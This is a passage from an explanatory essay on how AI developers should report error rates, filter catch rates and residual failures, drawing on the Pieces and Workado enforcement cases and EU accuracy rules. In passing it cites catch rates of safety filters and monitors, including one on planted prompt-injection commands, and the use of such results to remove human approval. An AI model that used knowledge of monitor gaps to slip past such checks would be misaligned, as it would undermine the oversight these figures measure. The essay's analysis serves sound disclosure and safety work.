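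The security argument for withholding details is strong for the text of successful attacks, the filter's instructions and descriptions of unfixed gaps. It is much weaker for the number of cases, the number of failures, the version tested, the grading rule and the confidence interval. An attacker gains little from learning that a developer tested 52 cases instead of 5,000, but a buyer learns a lot. A catch rate for a narrow category can be an exception. If a filter misses half of all attempts to leak data through one tool, publishing that rate before a fix would tell attackers which tool to use. The developer could publish the overall rate first and give a date by which it will publish the detailed rate, after the fix.

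Incidents can often be described in general terms too. The Mythos 5 review of the August report criticised Anthropic for redacting an entire incident, one of the most informative about its models' alignment, when it could have included a more abstract version. Anthropic called the criticisms fair but published the report without adding one.

### Cost, delay and the next measurement

Recomputing the figures and confirming the settings may take a day. Relabelling 600 answers at two minutes each takes 20 hours. A held-out test by another company takes longer, and Apollo's pilot lasted two weeks. The slowest checks are best saved for the figures that people will rely on most. Anthropic used its auto mode results to justify removing human approval by default, so a mistake in those results could do more damage than a wrong benchmark score.

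Waiting can also cause harm. Suppose a system produces 1,000 failures a week, and a new filter would cut the miss rate from 20% to 10%. Holding it back for two weeks of extra checks would let through another 200 failures. The developer can instead release the filter once it has good evidence of an improvement, and publish the catch rate after finishing the checks. But if the catch rate is the reason for removing another safeguard, such as a person who approves each action, the developer has to finish the checks first.

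Checks will still miss some mistakes, so a published figure needs a dated correction log like the one in the Astra card. Each entry should give the old value, the new value and the cause. OpenAI also updated some of its alignment tests in September and reported Astra's results on the new versions in an appendix, so later models have a current baseline.

A developer should remeasure whenever the model, the filter or the grading rule changes, and on a fixed date even if none of them does, because users change what they ask. It also helps to decide in advance what result would prompt an investigation. If the dose chatbot's residual rate is 0.48%, a monthly sample of 10,000 answers should contain about 48 errors that reached users. If the developer investigates at 63 or more, chance alone would prompt an investigation in about 2% of months. If the rate doubled, the count would almost certainly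 reach 63 within a month, but if the rate rose by only a quarter, it would do so in just over a third of months.

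## Wording the disclosure and the law on accuracy claims

Pieces Technologies, whose software summarises hospital patients' records for doctors, advertised a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 in 100,000. The number of errors this implies depends on whether Pieces counted summaries or single statements. The company had recently announced that it had generated more than 5.4 million summaries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. If the rate is per summary, fewer than about 54 summaries contained a severe hallucination. If it is per statement, and each summary has 30 statements, there could have been up to about 1,620 severe hallucinations.

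The Texas Attorney General announced a settlement with Pieces in September 2024, when at least four major Texas hospitals were sending the company patient data in real time. The attorney general alleged that the company's advertised error rates might have deceived hospitals about its product's accuracy and safety. But the office called the rates only "likely inaccurate", a weaker finding than a measured failure rate. The settlement was the first by a state attorney general over generative AI under a state consumer protection law, and it included no fine, according to Law360's *Takeaways From Texas AG's Novel AI Health Settlement* (2024).

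Pieces, which denies wrongdoing, told The HIPAA Journal (*Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm*) that the agreement dealt only with how it reported hallucination rates on its own severity scale, and didn't mention the safety of its products. It also pointed out that the industry has no common severity scale for hallucinations in hospital summaries. The lack of a common scale is a reasonable defence against a charge of breaking a standard, but it also means a hospital can't know what "severe" covers unless the company explains it.

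Under its settlement with the Texas Attorney General, Pieces must for five years state what any advertised metric for its generative AI means and how it calculated the figure, according to WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General's Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims*. It must also tell customers about known limitations, including the risk that an inaccurate output could injure a patient.

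Pieces doesn't have to explain a metric if it hires an independent auditor whose findings support the claim. This exception is weak because an auditor could confirm the calculation without doctors learning which errors count as severe. The terms, as WilmerHale describes them, also set no minimum sample size. A reader who learns the method can at least check whether Pieces tested roughly 300,000 cases without a failure, the number needed to support such a low rate.

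### A score from the wrong kind of text

In 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought a case against Workado, which advertised that its detector could tell human from AI writing with "98.3% accuracy". According to the FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, the company had neither built the underlying model nor tested it on the text its customers typically submitted. Students in Norway had trained the model for an undergraduate thesis, using research abstracts written by people and by ChatGPT. Workado promoted it mainly for marketing and other everyday text, including text by AI models that the students hadn't used.

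The 98.3% came from the students' tests on academic text. On non-academic text, their best accuracy was 74.5%, and the model detected only 53.2% of the AI-written texts. The students' project page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, gives an accuracy of 98.2% and a recall of 99.7% for research abstracts. If half the texts in each test were AI-written, and both non-academic figures come from the same test, the false alarm rates follow:

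| Text tested | Accuracy | AI-written text detected | Human-written text wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research abstracts | 98.2% | 99.7% | about 3% |
| Non-academic text | 74.5% | 53.2% | about 4% |

On these assumptions, the detector was almost as good with human-written everyday text as with abstracts, but it missed nearly half of the AI-written everyday text. The complaint's comparison to a coin toss is fair if the only question is whether AI-written text will be detected, but a coin toss would also flag half of all human writing. The false alarm rate matters most for a student wrongly accused of cheating, one of the harms the FTC mentions, and it can't be determined from either the 98.3% or the 53.2% figure.

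Even people writing about the case confused accuracy with catch rate. In its April 2025 announcement, the FTC called 53% the detector's "accuracy rate" on general content, although its complaint gives 53.2% as the share of AI-written text detected. CyberScoop made the opposite mistake, reporting Workado's 98% accuracy claim as a claim to detect AI-generated content 98% of the time. Buyers with less interest in the details will probably make the same mistakes.

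The students had labelled their results "in-domain", meaning the test texts were the same kind as the training texts. Workado's advertisements left that out. Adding three words to the claim, to make it "98.3% accuracy on research abstracts", would have shown marketers that the figure wasn't about their kind of text.

The FTC announced that its final order, which the commissioners approved 3–0, bars Workado from advertising how well its detectors work unless it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes the claim. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) adds that the evidence must be sufficient in quantity, quality and timeliness, and that Workado must post a description of it within a day of making a claim. A developer that tests a dose chatbot on exam questions and sells it to nurses would have much the same problem as Workado, even if it used a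 large number of questions.

### Accuracy statements under the EU AI Act

Both American cases concern claims that a company chose to make, whereas the European Union's AI Act will require developers of "high-risk" systems to state how accurate those systems are. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) divides these systems into two groups. One covers listed uses in areas such as education and law enforcement, and the other covers products, such as MRI scanners, that already need an outside safety assessment under EU law. A dose calculator sold as a medical device could be high-risk, but a general chatbot or coding agent usually wouldn't be, so the requirement wouldn't cover most of the figures that OpenAI and Anthropic publish.

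Under the EU AI Act, high-risk systems must achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy", and their instructions for use must declare the level and the metrics (European Commission, *Article 15*). Under *Article 13*, the instructions must give the accuracy that the provider has tested and validated and that "can be expected". Workado's 98.3% would probably have failed the "can be expected" requirement, since the students had tested it but marketers couldn't expect the same accuracy. The Act's explanatory text also urges providers to avoid misleading statements (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 74*).

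The Act doesn't say which metric to use or how high it must be. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues explain that "accuracy" in the Act means how well a system does its job, not the share of decisions that are right. Their example is an app that claims to detect melanoma, a skin cancer, with 99.8% accuracy. If two people in 1,000 had melanoma, an app that always answered "no" would also be right 99.8% of the time. Providers must therefore justify their choice of metrics in the technical documentation, and give accuracy levels for relevant groups of people as well as overall.

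European standards bodies are working on a standard for measuring accuracy, but Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect it to cover procedures and leave the hard choices, such as which errors are acceptable, to providers. The instructions for use go to the organisation that uses the system, so a hospital would receive the accuracy figures but its patients might never see them.

None of this applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, sets these starting dates:

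| High-risk systems | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as education and law enforcement | 2 December 2027 |
| Products under EU safety law, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

According to the regulation, late technical standards caused part of the delay. A system already on the market when the requirements start to apply is exempt until its design changes significantly, but providers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A hospital that buys a dose calculator in 2027 may therefore have to ask for accuracy figures in its contract.

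### Error rates under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act already applies, but only to online services that moderate what users post. It requires them to report "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of automated moderation (quoted in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*). In *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) object that the requirement doesn't specify which content to test or who decides what counts as a violation. They argue for reading "accuracy" as precision and recall, because ordinary accuracy is unsuitable when violations are rare. Davy called the indicators platforms had published by then "essentially meaningless".

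YouTube's report for the second half of 2025, which uses the newer templates, gives the recall of 0.15% described earlier alongside an accuracy of 98.9%. Under the Act's wording alone, YouTube might have published only the accuracy, which looks reassuring by itself. Readers still need a description of the sample and the graders to compare the report's three percentages with another platform's.

Numbers reported in a common template can still be wrong. Trujillo and colleagues found problems with formatting, timeliness, consistency and completeness at all eight platforms they studied. YouTube, for example, reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million residents. Google said that privacy limits on tracking people across devices may lead to overcounting, but the figure covers signed-in users, whom it should be able to count more reliably.

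Official statistics can also be misread as error rates. According to the European Commission, platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users appealed through their internal systems. This doesn't mean 30% of all moderation decisions were wrong, because people are more likely to appeal when they think they have a good case, and many who could appeal never do. Davy cites a 2019 expert report, commissioned by Facebook, that recommended publishing reversal rates but not as the only public measure of accuracy.

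AI developers could usefully copy the European Commission's rules on correcting platforms' transparency reports. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) lets platforms publish a revised report to fix errors or reflect changes of method, but they must mark the version and date and keep every version public for at least five years. Snap published its report for late 2025 on 27 February 2026 and replaced it on 1 April with the *European Union DSA Transparency Report (Version 2.0)* (2026), which points readers to the original. Readers can compare the two versions, which they can't do when a developer overwrites a wrong score.

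### Rewriting "2% error rate, 90% caught"

The legal requirements leave many details open, so a developer has to write most of the disclosure without a template. For the dose chatbot, the starting point is the claim "2% error rate, 90% caught". Suppose the developer saves the chatbot's answers, including those the filter blocks, so that pharmacists can check a random sample. The developer could then improve the claim step by step:

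1. Define the failure and the unit: "2% of the chatbot's answers about medicine doses differ from the hospital's reference list, even if only by harmless rounding." Readers can now see that the 2% isn't the rate of dangerous advice.
2. Describe the sample, the dates and the graders: "Two pharmacists checked 10,000 answers from September 2026, chosen at random from ordinary use, with one answer per user. They did not know what the filter had done, and a third pharmacist settled disagreements."
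3. Give the count and the interval: "They found 200 wrong answers (2.0%, 95% interval 1.7% to 2.3%)."
4. Identify the cases behind the catch rate. The 90% came from 1,000 known errors that the developer had collected, most of them obvious. The 200 errors from ordinary use are a better test.
5. Include coverage: "The filter checked 150 of the 200 wrong answers and stopped 114. The other 50 went out through the voice feature, which it does not check." The catch rate is 76% of the errors it checked, but only 57% of all errors.
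6. Report the false alarms: "The filter also blocked 74 of the 9,800 correct answers (0.8%)."
7. State the measured residual rate: "86 wrong answers reached users, or 0.86% of all answers about doses."
8. Add the version tested and the known gaps, so that nobody applies the figures to a later model or to questions that the sample barely covered.

The original claim implies that 0.2% of answers are wrong and reach users. The measured rate is more than four times higher, even though the 2% error rate was right and the filter caught 90% of the test set.

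For an advertisement or the top of a product page, one sentence is enough:

"In a September 2026 check by pharmacists, about 20 of every 1,000 answers about medicine doses were wrong; our filter stopped 11 of those, and 9 reached users."

A short table can go directly below it, with 95% intervals in brackets:

| Item | Disclosure |
|---|---|
| System | Chatbot version 4.2 and filter version 1.7, default settings |
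| What counts as wrong | Any difference from the hospital's reference dose, including harmless rounding |
| Sample | 10,000 random answers about doses, 1–30 September 2026, one per user |
| Graders | Two pharmacists, with a third for disagreements; none saw the filter's decisions |
| Wrong answers | 200 of 10,000: 2.0% (1.7% to 2.3%) |
| Wrong answers the filter checked | 150 of 200: 75% (69% to 80%) |
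| Wrong answers the filter stopped | 114 of 200: 57% (50% to 64%) |
| Correct answers the filter blocked | 74 of 9,800: 0.8% (0.6% to 0.9%) |
| Wrong answers that reached users | 86 of 10,000: 0.86% (0.7% to 1.1%) |
| Of these, could injure a patient | 6 of 10,000: 0.06% (0.03% to 0.13%) |
| Known gaps | No filter on voice answers; too few questions about children for a separate rate |
| Next measurement | January 2027 |

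In the row on possible injuries, only six of the 86 answers behind the 0.86% rate were dangerous, and the other 80 were less serious. The definition matters because someone who reads only the percentage might assume that all 86 were dangerous. Six cases are also too few to give a precise rate, and the true rate of dangerous answers could be about twice as high.

### How readers interpret risk figures

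The one-sentence version uses whole-number counts, which helped students in the randomised trial described earlier. Most students given counts still got the answer wrong, so a disclosure shouldn't leave the reader to do the calculation. "9 reached users" gives the answer, while "2% error rate, 57% caught" makes the reader subtract and multiply.

All three numbers in the sentence also refer to the same 1,000 answers. If the developer wrote that 1 answer in 50 is wrong and 1 in 116 reaches a user, a hurried reader might think 1 in 116 is the larger risk.

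A relative change can make a small difference look large. In 1995 British regulators warned that newer contraceptive pills roughly doubled the risk of blood clots, and many women stopped taking them. The increase was about one case per 7,000 women. In AI disclosures, the effect usually favours the developer. OpenAI's 53% reduction in flagged coding tasks was a fall from 135 to 63 flags per 100,000 tasks. Both descriptions are accurate, but a company needs the second to estimate how many flags to expect from its own tasks. The dose chatbot's developer could say that the filter "cuts errors by 57%" if the same sentence gives the fall from 20 to 9 per 1,000.

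Even an absolute rate is hard to judge without a comparison. Anthropic's 89% catch rate on planted commands is easier to judge beside the 13.6% that human testers refused. For the dose chatbot, the obvious comparison is with nurses who look up the same questions in a reference book. The chatbot's 86 wrong answers in 10,000 would be an improvement if the pharmacists, using the same rule, found 150 in 10,000 from the nurses, but worse if they found only 50. As with the definitions, the developer should choose the comparison before seeing the results.

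### The cost of careful wording

The objection that hardly anyone reads long qualifications is a good reason to keep the headline short, but the Workado case shows that the headline also has to be true without its footnotes. The students' "in-domain" label was accurate, but it was lost as soon as someone copied only the number. Limits that change the meaning of a figure, such as the kind of text or the share of errors the filter never checks, belong in the same sentence as the figure or in the figure itself. The graders' qualifications and the exact settings can go in the table, since few readers will misunderstand the headline without them.

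Careful developers may also get worse headlines than vague or silent ones. Suppose a competitor with an equally good chatbot keeps advertising "2% error rate, 90% caught". A journalist who multiplies the 2% by the 10% of errors not caught gets 0.2%, and could report that the careful developer's product lets through four times as many errors. A company that publishes nothing avoids the comparison and gives the FTC or the Texas attorney general no accuracy claim to challenge, so laws against deceptive advertising do little to encourage disclosure.

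A company that publishes no error rates may still have them. According to Davy, the experts who reported to Facebook in 2019 asked it to publish precision and recall. Facebook replied that ambiguous cases would complicate such measures, though it already used them internally. Ambiguity is a difficulty, but a company can deal with it by publishing both a strict and a lenient rate.

If every provider had to publish the same figures, honest ones would be at less of a disadvantage. Under the Digital Services Act, Facebook and YouTube both had to publish their recall, so neither could look better by leaving it out. The AI Act will help less with comparisons, because providers choose their own metrics. Without waiting for either law, a large buyer such as a hospital group could require every bidder to fill in the same table, using the group's questions and its choice of pharmacists.

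Developers can also test the wording before they publish it. They could show the sentence to 50 nurses and ask how many wrong answers in every 1,000 would reach them. If many say two when the correct answer is nine, the sentence needs rewriting.
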